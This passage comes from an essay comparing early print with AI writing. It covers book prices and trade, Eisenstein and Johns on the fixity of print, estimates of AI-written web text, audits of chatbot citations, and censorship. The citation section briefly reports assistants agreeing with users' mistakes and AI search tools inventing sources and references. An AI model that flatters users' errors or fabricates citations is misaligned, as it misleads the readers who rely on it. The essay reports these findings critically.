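One of Dondi's price comparisons contains a conversion error. In 1461 a Venetian monastery paid 18 ducats for a guide to church ritual printed in Mainz, and in the 1480s de Madiis sold a Venetian edition of the same work for 50 soldi. Dondi converts the earlier price to 1,240 soldi, but that is the value of 10 ducats, and 18 ducats come to 2,232 soldi. The price therefore fell about 45-fold. However, the Mainz edition was printed on parchment and the Venetian one on paper, and in the ledger parchment copies cost about six times as much as paper ones. After adjusting for that, the price fell about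 sevenfold in some 25 years, or less if the monastery's price included a binding.

### Gutenberg's debts and the trade that followed

Documents from the time contradict Palmer's vivid illustration of the distribution problem, in which Gutenberg is stuck with nearly 300 unsold Bibles. In March 1455 Aeneas Silvius Piccolomini, an Italian bishop who later became pope, wrote to a cardinal about a man he had seen in Frankfurt the previous year with sheets of a printed Bible. Witnesses had told him there were 158 copies, or perhaps 180. He doubted he could get the cardinal one, because people said every copy had a buyer before the printers finished. Rylands Collections (2025) prints the letter in translation.

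Piccolomini was repeating hearsay, but physical evidence supports him. Six of the surviving copies went to buyers in Erfurt, about 200 kilometres from Mainz, and the University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible* describes the edition as selling widely across Europe. Mainz printers may have had distant customers even before the Bible was ready. Bookbinders in Leipzig and the Danube valley later cut up old grammar books from Gutenberg's shop for scrap, and Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz* takes the fragments as a sign of an established long-distance trade in schoolbooks.

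Gutenberg's trouble was more likely debt. His partner, Johann Fust, sued him in late 1455 to recover large loans that had paid for paper, vellum, ink and wages. Gutenberg replied that most of the money was an investment in a joint business. Because a printer had to spend so much before the first sale, a lender who demanded early repayment could ruin him even if his books were selling.

Palmer also says that the bank that seized Gutenberg's press went bankrupt, but Fust did not. He and Peter Schoeffer, a former scribe, formed a firm that the University of Oxford's *Fust and Schoeffer in Mainz, 1457-1466* calls very successful. Their first publication was a psalter in two versions, one for the archdiocese of Mainz and one for monasteries, so they knew roughly who would buy it before they set the type. According to Bridwell Library's *Peter Schoeffer*, Fust died in 1466 on a bookselling tour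 in Paris, and a few years later Schoeffer printed an advertisement for 21 editions.

Palmer's account is better supported for many of the printers who came next. Craftsmen could copy the press quickly, but the historian Andrew Pettegree explains in an interview excerpted in Market Designer's *The market for books (right after the invention of printing)* (2010) that they had to guess what to print for a public that saw no particular need to buy books. The first printers in Italy sold through local shops and patrons, as scribes had, and the University of Oxford's *Distribution* reports that many copies went unsold. Historians have long described a crisis of overproduction in Venice in 1472. Dondi interprets it as a stage when printers could make hundreds of copies but could not yet reach customers they didn't know.

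Venice's ships let its printers sell a book in many cities at once. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Palmer explains that a Venetian printer with 300 Bibles could give ten copies to each of thirty captains, all sailing for different cities. On land, printers distributed their books through fairs. A printer would spend the year printing 1,000 copies of one book, take them to a fair such as Frankfurt's, trade with the other printers, and go home with five copies each of 200 books. He then needed only five buyers in his own town for each title. The effect is visible in de Madiis's shop, where about a third of the 688 editions that Dondi and a colleague have identified came from outside Venice, including some from Basel and Cologne.

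Transporting books was still expensive. Dittmar cites contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers that added 20% to a book's price for a journey of about 360 kilometres, and a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Spain that cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. He and Seabold therefore describe trade between cities as extremely costly, with many printers holding a local monopoly. Zhao, an economic historian who has also criticised the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument, finds instead that printers between 1450 and 1550 specialised in different titles and traded them heavily. The disagreement may come partly from differences between kinds of print. Bound books travelled further than booklets and handbills, which made up much of a press's output and seldom left town.

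Printing favoured places that already had networks for reaching buyers. Danny Reviews' review of Pettegree's *The Book in the Renaissance* lists Paris, Lyon, Antwerp and Venice among the cities where printing had become concentrated by the end of the sixteenth century. By then the press was an old and well-understood machine, but a small-town printer who owned one was still a long way from the buyers.

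### Who gained from cheaper books

Most buyers were townspeople who needed to read and calculate for their work, such as merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors, teachers and better-off artisans. Before 1501, 72% of books were in Latin, which shut out most people who could read only their own language. By the late 1500s, printers were issuing both scholarly and popular books in everyday languages. People who lived far from a press depended on what travelling pedlars carried.

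Thomas Platter, born in 1499, was a poor student at a school where nine teachers lectured at once in the same room. Nobody had a printed book, so the teachers had to dictate each text before explaining it. He started his formal schooling at 18 and later worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books, from which he taught himself Greek and Hebrew. He became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer. His autobiography is good evidence that cheap books could change a poor man's life, but few rope makers wrote autobiographies, so it doesn't show how common his experience was.

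Professors did well too. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker. Salaries rose sharply after presses reached Italy in the 1460s and 1470s, most of all for teachers of subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Dittmar and Seabold think print spread scholars' reputations further, so universities and rulers competed harder for the best of them. That is plausible, but other changes in Italy in the same decades may also have raised salaries. If they are right, cheaper books widened the pay gap between the most educated people and everyone else.

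Living writers gained less at first. Print in the 1480s gave many more people access to old texts, but very few writers gained an audience for new ones. Dondi lists the 26 works that de Madiis sold at the lowest prices. Six are from antiquity, eleven are medieval, and nine are by humanists or other recent writers, most of whom had died before the ledger opened. Printers took less risk with a grammar that schools had used for generations than with a new book.

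### "The printing press democratized knowledge"

Drimmer objects to nearly every word of this phrase. If "the printing press" means stamping marks on a surface, people in ancient Mesopotamia did that with carved seals, and Asian printers did it with woodblocks. If it means Gutenberg's machine, it would have accomplished little without paper mills, roads, boats and, above all, readers. Many people must already have been able to read, because German businessmen would hardly have invested so much money in a product with no market.

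Drimmer objects to "democratized" because the word describes giving more people a say in government, whereas the press made a commodity cheaper, and some commodities damage democracy when more people own them. Drimmer's last objection is to "knowledge". People learn a great deal without books, and a lot of what printers sold was nonsense, which could be lethal, as the handbook for witch-hunters shows.

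Drimmer is right that readers existed before the press, but the book de Madiis sold most often was for people who could not read yet. It cost 4 soldi or less, so a builder could buy one for a child with a morning's wages. According to Zhao's research on the wider market, printers had more reason than scribes to produce short, simple books for poorer and less educated buyers. Zhao suggests that the supply of these books created popular demand for literacy. If so, printing helped create new readers for its books, though it needed some readers to begin with.

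Using some historical literacy estimates to show that more books produced more readers is circular, because the estimates were themselves calculated from the number of books. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimated book production in Western Europe over thirteen centuries and concluded that its growth after 1450 probably came from lower prices and higher literacy. As Baselight's *Charting The "Rise Of The West"* explains, the study worked back to literacy from the number of books per person, using book prices and an assumed elasticity of 1.4, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1.4%. On that assumption, a two-thirds fall in price multiplies sales by about 4.7 with no new readers, and the method in effect attributes any growth beyond that to literacy.

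It is fair to say that the press made reading matter affordable to many townspeople in its first fifty years. Drimmer's political objection still stands, because none of this evidence concerns who governed. The comparison with print is most misleading when people use it to promise that AI will let everyone publish, because early print mostly widened access to reading.

### What a pamphlet costs now

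An eight-page pamphlet like those of the Reformation has about 3,000 words. Someone who writes and revises 500 words an hour would need six hours, which costs $180 at $30 an hour. A language model would produce about 4,000 tokens of finished text, but many models first write out working that the user may not see, so the total might be 20,000 tokens. At $25 per million tokens, roughly what developers paid for strong models in 2026, that costs 50 cents. Even at ten times the price it would cost $5, and many people could get a similar draft free from a chatbot.

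The draft may contain mistakes, so suppose the author spends an hour checking it, which also costs $30. Suppose also that printing and delivering a paper copy costs $1.

| Cost | By hand | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $180 | $0.50 |
| An extra hour of checking | none | $30 |
| **Total if posted online** | **$180** | **$30.50** |
| Printing and delivering 1,000 copies | $1,000 | $1,000 |
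| **Total on paper** | **$1,180** | **$1,030.50** |

The model cuts the cost of an online pamphlet by about 83%, but the cost of a printed one by only 13%, because the copies cost far more than the text. Nearly all the remaining cost of the online pamphlet is for checking, which an author who doesn't care whether it is true can skip.

Language models are most useful to people who could not have written a pamphlet themselves, perhaps because they left school early or are writing in a second language. Otherwise they would have to pay a writer, which typically costs hundreds of dollars for a commercial article. Early print helped these people much less, because they still needed a printer willing to cover the cost.

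### How much AI text is on the web

Who can publish depends on how well software can recognise AI-written text, and there are two main methods. One is to train a classifier on labelled examples. The firm Pangram trained a small language model on human, AI-written and AI-edited passages until it could score new ones. The other, used by a program called Binoculars, is to measure how predictable a passage is to language models, since text written by one model tends to be more predictable to others than human writing is.

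Both kinds make mistakes, but researchers who know the error rates can correct for them. If a share *p* of pages contains AI text, and a detector catches a share *s* of those pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, it flags *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all pages. Solving for *p* gives (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For example, if a detector flags 10% of pages, catches 80% of those with AI text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the true share is about 11.4%.

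Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use a more elaborate version of this correction. They drew 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, ran one or two detectors on each, and estimated the detectors' errors separately for different languages and kinds of site. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone had a language model, to measure how often the detectors flag human writing as AI. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

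Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used one of the same detectors on the same archive, for English pages only, and got a much lower figure: 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Both figures could be right about the same set of pages only if Pew's detector missed about 60% of the AI text. That is possible where AI only touched up the wording, but the choice of pages probably explains much of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, whereas Pew scored everything it collected, including, as Search Engine Journal points out, forums and home pages. A reasonable estimate is that AI wrote or helped write between a tenth and a quarter of the web.

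The share is higher among newer pages: Pew found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing firm Graphite, looked only at English-language articles and counted those that were mostly AI-written.

| Study | Pages counted | AI share | How it handles errors |
|---|---|---|---|
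| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% | Estimates them and corrects the total |
| Pew | English, July 2026 | 10% | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Pew | The same, dated after ChatGPT | 35% | As above |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Three detectors; wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of human articles and missed 0.1% to 2% of AI ones |

Graphite's error rates are for text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. The firm did not test articles that people drafted with AI and then rewrote, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles now mix human and AI writing.

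Graphite also finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed close to half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find faster growth across the whole web in the same period. If AI steadily wrote half of new articles, those articles would raise its share of the whole web more and more slowly as that share approached half. AI text must therefore be spreading through other kinds of pages, such as shop listings and company sites, or people must be replacing old pages faster than they used to.

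Scientific papers need a different method, because researchers often use AI only to polish a paragraph. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared how often words appeared in 2024 abstracts with what earlier trends predicted. Words that language models overuse, such as "delves", appeared far more often than expected. They concluded from the size of the excess that AI had processed at least 13.5% of that year's biomedical abstracts. The estimate is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words, though some authors may also have picked them up from reading AI text. The figure is now two years old, so the share today is probably much higher.

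Nobody has a comparable measurement for books, most of which are behind paywalls, where researchers cannot collect the text. Amazon, which lets authors sell e-books directly, gave one indication of the volume in September 2023, when it limited each account to three new titles a day, a limit hardly any human author would ever have reached.

### How much of it people read

Visokay and colleagues also compared how common AI text was across sites ranked by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. In the most central group, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, the share was 27.5%. The gap barely changed when the researchers allowed for differences in language, length and type of site.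 The two least central groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021.

Links are only an indirect measure of readership, and a small site can have a devoted audience, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that found AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. In a separate study, Graphite reports that articles written mostly by AI rarely appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers. It suspects that this is why their share stopped growing, as marketers found that such articles did not bring in visitors, but it has not measured their traffic.

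Reading a text still takes as long as it did before AI. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word pamphlet takes 12 minutes to read, so a thousand readers together spend 200 hours on it, whether it took six hours to write or one. If writers produce ten times as many pamphlets and people read no more than before, the average pamphlet gets a tenth of the readers. A small readership is enough for some purposes. A dog-walking service in Louisville, for example, needs a page that a few dozen neighbours can find, and a model can write that perfectly well.

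### Paying for checking and for an audience

When text becomes easier to produce, the people who sort good texts from bad for readers have more work. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, has volunteer moderators who screen each submission. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more narrow papers with little content. On October 1, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the rule a stopgap.

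*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, from Times Higher Education in November, reports that the server received 42,152 papers in October, a record at the time. The cap probably affects few people, since most researchers post less often than it allows and co-authors can take turns submitting. Spending ten minutes on each October paper would take about 7,000 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time moderators for the month. Some of the growth must be good research that AI has helped people finish sooner. A limit per person applies regardless of quality, so it can delay a productive researcher's three strong papers while letting through a newcomer's single weak one.

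In politics, reaching voters costs more than producing the message. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing the journalism institute Poynter, that campaigns and their supporters had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that month's US midterm elections. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024, mainly because 2024 spending was so low, at most about $62,000 by implication. The $187 million paid for showing the ads to people. AI can make a video for a fraction of what a film crew charges, but platforms and television stations still charge to show it, so a poor campaign can now afford to make an ad but not to show it widely.

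Counts of AI text on the web leave out the answers chatbots give their users, because those answers never enter a web archive. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots questions, so if someone uses a model to write a helpful page about tenants' rights, the tenants may have already asked a chatbot.

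## Identical copies, errors and traceable sources

Checking accounts for most of the remaining cost of an AI-written pamphlet, and it is easier when everyone has the same text and can see where its claims came from. Many people credit print with providing both. Elizabeth Eisenstein, the historian Dewar relied on, made the fullest case for this view in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), and most of its steps already appear in her article *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968).

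### Eisenstein's case for fixity

Eisenstein begins with the number of books a scholar could have at hand. A hard-working copyist finished about two books a year, while a printer's edition usually ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. A scholar who had once travelled from library to library could now buy several authorities and read them side by side, which made their contradictions obvious. Printers also reissued bad material, such as Ptolemy's second-century maps along with medieval maps of the world, but Eisenstein thought even this jumble helped by encouraging people to sort it out.

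Eisenstein then considers many readers owning the same book. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that a scribe makes one unnoticed mistake in every 1,000 words, or 100 in a book of 100,000 words. Five hundred manuscripts copied from one original then contain 50,000 mistakes, mostly in different places. An equally careless typesetter also makes 100 mistakes, but all 500 printed copies share them. Anyone who finds one can identify it by page and line, and the printer can publish a single list of corrections, called errata, for every owner. Eisenstein points out that Erasmus could issue errata in the sixteenth century, whereas Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin around the year 400, could not. Identical copies also made some blunders famous. In 1631 London printers left "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the authorities fined them. Eisenstein thought identical copies mattered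 even more for maps, diagrams and tables than for prose.

Eisenstein considered preservation possibly the most important effect of printing. Manuscripts burned, rotted and wore out, and each recopying added mistakes. In 1417 the Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of *De rerum natura*, Lucretius's Roman poem about atoms. That manuscript has since disappeared, and in her account the future of the copy made from it was uncertain until a printer issued the poem in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600.

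Once scholars could count on a result surviving, they could spend less effort on copying and memorising, and each generation could start where the previous one had stopped. Eisenstein called this fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, two French historians of the book, doubted that print had sped up the adoption of new theories, noting that Copernicus's 1543 book, which argued that the planets circle the Sun, had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein replied that the astronomer Erasmus Reinhold had published tables based on it in 1551, which came into wide use.

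Eisenstein did not think that print guaranteed accuracy. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of a set of mystical writings that readers attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. In the early 1600s, the scholar Isaac Casaubon showed that the writings dated from about the third century AD. Printed copies had spread the false attribution for more than a century, but they also gave Casaubon a stable text to examine.

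### Johns on piracy and trust

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, thought Eisenstein had confused cause and effect. In *The Nature of the Book* (1998) he argued that printed books were reliable only because authors, printers and readers made them so. A Times Higher Education review, *Printing practice done by the book* (2000), found this part of his argument convincing.

Johns's evidence comes mainly from science. Rogue publishers made quick, poor copies of Galileo's 1610 drawings of the Moon, and these copies circulated throughout Europe. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe avoided such trouble by printing his own observations and delivering them by hand to noblemen and universities, according to *The Nature of the Book* in The Austin Chronicle. Johns also used the First Folio, the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays. No two copies are alike because its printers bound corrected and uncorrected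 sheets together.

Readers therefore needed other reasons to trust a book. In London the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print what. The Royal Society, founded in 1660 to promote experimental science, copied the idea. According to Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes on Johns's book, when the Society received a book it asked one or more fellows to read it and report back, and other members relied on their judgment. The Society could then enter a discovery in its own register with the discoverer's name and the date. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, published reports in a journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. Johns interprets the journal, the experimental paper and the book review as practical answers to readers' distrust of print.

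His strangest case concerns the history of printing itself. In the 1660s Richard Atkyns, who wanted the courts to treat printing as the king's property, claimed that royal agents had bribed a workman named Corsellis to bring the craft to Oxford. His proof was a manuscript in Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. Antiquarians looked for it in vain, but they could not rule out that someone had borrowed it. The story became widely accepted, and in 1674 a family named Corsellis put it on a gravestone. Historians who fought over such claims began to add footnotes and appendices to support their authority, partly because print had made it easy to cite documents that did not exist.

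### The 2002 exchange and what remains in dispute

Eisenstein and Johns debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002, and *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes both sides. Eisenstein thought they agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but she objected that Johns treated the change from handwriting to print as inconsequential. She also accused him of skipping over centuries and of confusing the arrival of print shops in the 1400s with the industrial printing of four hundred years later. Johns replied that he too counted the beginning of print culture among the most important events in Western history, but he disagreed with her explanation. He attributed the power to preserve texts to "printing put to use in particular ways", not to printing itself.

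Much of this disagreement arises because Eisenstein compares printed books with manuscripts, while Johns compares them with the dependable books that modern readers expect. Pirated Moon drawings show that print didn't guarantee accuracy, but they don't show that scribes did better. In the invented example above, five pirate editions with 100 new mistakes each would bring the total to 600, still far below 50,000.

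The comparison depends on how careful scribes were, which historians dispute. In a 1980 review, quoted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, the historian Anthony Grafton complained that Eisenstein underrated how stable a handwritten text could be. Historians also disagree about when and why print became reliable. Johns (2006), reviewing a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, agreed with him that standard texts were a cultural achievement to which the press was only one contributor, and that the effects credited to Gutenberg did not fully develop until the nineteenth century. But Johns conceded that nobody had yet written a synthesis to rival Eisenstein's.

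Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early modern books, thinks Eisenstein's main claim is stronger than she made it, although he reports that most specialists believe Johns has discredited it. He thinks both sides pay too much attention to books. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, the certificates in which the Church granted remission of sins, and in 1499–1500 one printer made 142,950 of them for a single monastery. A one-page form is much easier to keep identical than a long book, and each certificate had blanks where a clerk recorded the buyer's name and the date by hand.

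Most of this evidence fits a middle position, in which the press made near-identical copies cheap but people had to build the institutions that made them trustworthy. Qadri and colleagues class identical copies as structural, but Johns's evidence suggests that the fixity of printed texts was partly contingent. If so, people may also be able to build what AI doesn't supply.

### Answers that change from run to run

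A chatbot usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can lead to different answers. A developer can lower the temperature, the setting that controls how varied those choices are, until the program always takes the most likely token. Even then the answer may change, because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on which requests they process together. Answers may also change when a company replaces its model or a search tool finds different pages. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact described this inconsistency in the title of its first AI benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

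An AI assistant's answer also depends on what the user already believes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites research in which assistants agreed with a user's mistake instead of correcting it. A printed almanac, by contrast, gives every reader the same date for Easter, even those who expect a different one.

Errata are nearly impossible for chatbot answers. If a million people ask a chatbot for a date and it gets the date wrong 5% of the time, it gives 50,000 wrong answers, most of them in private conversations and many in different words. Readers cannot compare copies, and the company has no practical way to correct those answers. But it can correct future answers quickly by changing the model or its search tool, whereas a printer had to wait for a second edition.

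An AI model can be as fixed as a printed book. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can store the file, record the request and the random choices made in generating the answer, and reproduce that answer years later on the same setup. People who use a chatbot through a company's service generally cannot do this.

### An index points and a model infers

An index leads a reader to a page with an author and a place of publication, but a model that infers its answers does not. During training, each passage slightly changes weights that millions of other passages also change, so no part of the finished model corresponds to a single source.

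Qadri and colleagues describe several consequences of this. Readers judge a sentence by Jane Austen differently from a Reddit post on the same theme, but a model may state claims from a scientific paper and a chat forum in the same confident prose. Readers also lose the chance discoveries that come from looking along a shelf or down a page of results. Disagreement becomes harder to see because a model may give one answer today and another tomorrow without showing the user both. And a model's answer, unlike a signed encyclopedia entry, has no author who made the judgment and to whom a reader can write with objections.

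They offer arguments for all this but no measurements, and the blending is less complete than they imply. Models can recite word for word passages that occur very often in their training data, such as famous speeches. More importantly, a reader usually needs to know whether a good source supports a claim, not where the model learned it. A historian who remembers a date but not where she read it can look it up and cite a reference. A model with a search tool can do the same, so it is worth measuring how often its references support its claims.

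### Audits of AI citations

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that in their first test, ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In the second, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, they put 1,600 queries to eight tools in early 2025. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, and xAI's chatbot Grok was wrong 94% of the time. The researchers had chosen excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. But few people ask a chatbot to identify a quotation, so these rates are weak evidence of how accurate everyday answers are.

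The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested something closer to normal use. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, including whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists then judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025). The full report counts an answer as having a sourcing problem if, for example, it attributes a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it.

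| Audit | Sample | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, first test | 200 queries to ChatGPT Search | Confidently wrong identification | 73% |
| Tow Center, 2025 | 1,600 queries to eight tools | Wrong identification | over 60% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | About 3,000 answers from four assistants | Any significant problem | 45% |
| The same | The same | Significant sourcing problem | 31% |
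| The same | The same | Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The 45% includes answers that lacked context or presented opinion as fact, so it does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The 20% is the better guide to factual accuracy, and it is high for a news source.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini accounted for more than half the failures. All four generate text in the way that Qadri and colleagues describe, so the gap must come from how each company built its search tool and chose to display links. This is strong evidence that much of the loss of provenance is avoidable. The remaining 17% may be closer to what text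 generation itself causes, although better design might reduce that too.

The failures also became less common. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a BBC study published in February 2025, compared with 37% in the EBU study that October. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so current rates are probably lower.

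Invented sources are the closest modern equivalent of Atkyns's manuscript. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists made-up links separately from links that readers cannot open and credit given to the wrong outlet. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a test that used a made-up theory, "Jevin's theory of social echoes". Two AI search tools, Perplexity and Arc, described the theory confidently and supplied graphs and bogus references.

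Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports a more recent test in which NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites, wrote queries based on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A search engine can lead readers to a propaganda page whose source is easy to trace, so knowing where a claim came from helps only readers who know which sources to trust.

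### What search and training-data tracing can restore

A model with search can cite pages that readers can check, but it may write mostly from what it learned in training and then attach a page that seems to agree. A link can also lead to text that another model wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of whether AI search tools cite such pages, refers to NewsGuard's list of 2,089 news sites that publish AI-generated articles without saying so. A link to one of these sites doesn't show that a person checked the claim.

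Training-data tracing looks for the origin of the answer itself. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, which searches the trillions of tokens used to train its own models for long passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model took it from that document. Another method, influence functions, estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document counted for more in training. Anthropic researchers applied it to large models in 2023 and found that the influence on a typical answer was spread across many documents, which supports Qadri and colleagues' account of blending. Outsiders can use either method only if a developer publishes its training data, and the largest companies do not.

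Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through the links they are given. Most readers of books probably ignore footnotes too, but one reader who checks a printed footnote can expose an error to everyone who owns the book. Someone who catches a false citation in a private chat usually corrects it only for themselves.

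## How churches and governments control new media

The Stationers' Company, whose register helped Londoners trust printed books, also policed the book trade for the government. Its officers searched workshops for illegal books.

An authority that wants to control a medium can act at several points between the machine and the reader.

| Where the authority acts | Print | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A legal limit on the number of printing houses | Limits on exporting advanced chips |
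| The producer | Compulsory guild membership, prison | Registration of AI services |
| The text before release | A censor reads the manuscript | Officials test the model with questions |
| The distributor | Customs searches, raids on bookshops | Blocks on foreign services |
| The reader | Penalties for owning a banned book | Accounts tied to a real name |

Acting near the top of the table usually takes fewer resources, because there are far fewer printers than readers. Pre-publication licensing, which bars printers from publishing a text until an authority approves it, belongs in the third row.

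### Licensing in England

English printers had needed official approval for their texts since 1538. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave the Stationers' Company a charter that barred almost everyone except its members from printing, and let its officers search any printing house and seize what they found. This gave the Crown unpaid enforcers and the Company a legal way to shut down competitors. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court, also limited printing capacity by capping the number of master printers at twenty, apart from the royal and university printers, and the number of type founders at four.

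These controls collapsed when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641. George Thomason, a London bookseller, collected more than 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and books from the next two decades. The Company petitioned Parliament for new controls, and in June 1643 Parliament passed a licensing order. Ada Palmer, in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), describes the Company stoking fear of Catholic pamphlets and then offering to run the censorship itself for a fee. She places this early in the century, but its 1643 petition is the clearest case of the Company presenting its commercial interest as public safety.

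John Milton attacked the licensing order in *Areopagitica* (1644), arguing that truth would win in open debate. Parliament ignored him and passed a fuller licensing law in 1662. Two years later, the government executed the printer John Twyn for printing a book that justified rebellion.

England's Licensing Act needed renewing every few years, and in 1695 the House of Commons let it lapse, mostly for practical reasons. The Stationers' Company's monopoly kept books expensive, officials held up imported books at the docks, and people resented the searches. Three new London newspapers appeared that year, and printers began to set up in provincial towns. The government still prosecuted critics for seditious libel and taxed newspapers from 1712, but printers no longer needed permission before publishing.

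Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation tends to entrench established firms. The Stationers fit this pattern very well. Dickinson, a law professor, would rather rely on existing general laws. England after 1695 supports that preference less well, because seditious libel was a general law and ministers used it against printers who criticised them.

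### The Index and the people who enforced it

Church law distinguishes between examining a text before printing and forbidding a book already in circulation, according to Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*. The Church did both, but its lists of forbidden books, known as Indexes, were mainly the second kind. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) traces the first formal list to the University of Paris in 1544. Pope Paul IV's Roman Index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion but were by people who had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and a papal commission issued a revised list in 1564 with rules for controlling print. The Index lasted until 1966, according to Reading Religion's *The Index of Prohibited Books*.

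Local rulers decided how much effect the Church's censorship had. France and most of Germany did not accept the 1564 Index, and Spain kept its own. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* (2023), Palmer compares the inquisitions, the Church's courts for heresy, to an international charity because they had to borrow police and prisons from local governments. They therefore tended to pursue whatever those governments wanted to suppress.

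Printers employed the news writers, whose job was to move information between cities as fast as possible, so a printer in trouble usually found out before the officers arrived. Palmer is right that authorities had much more control over large books, which took a long time to print, than over anonymous pamphlets that a shop printed overnight. But her claim in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the Inquisition never managed to arrest printers is too strong. An inquisitor convicted the Lyon printer Étienne Dolet in 1542, and the French authorities executed him four years later.

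Some censors did not try very hard. In the eighteenth century, many of the French king's censors were recent graduates who hoped to become authors, and they let a lot through. When Rome ordered Paris to burn the *Encyclopédie*, the great reference work of the Enlightenment, officials carried a copy to the fire, set it aside, and burned theological pamphlets by a Catholic sect instead.

The Church also offered printers rewards for obedience. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who held a licence, published more than forty editions of one officially approved Catholic prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

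Inquisitors often made people cut passages from books they already owned instead of destroying the books. In his sixteenth-century encyclopedia of animals, Conrad Gessner thanked the "learned and excellent" scholars who had sent him drawings. Owners had to ink out those words wherever the scholar was a Protestant, but could keep the name, the drawing and all the information about the animal. In Clearer Thinking, Palmer interprets the black lines as a repeated lesson that Protestants were bad. She believes most censorship works by making people censor themselves. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, René Descartes withdrew a book he was about to publish and spent years making it more orthodox.

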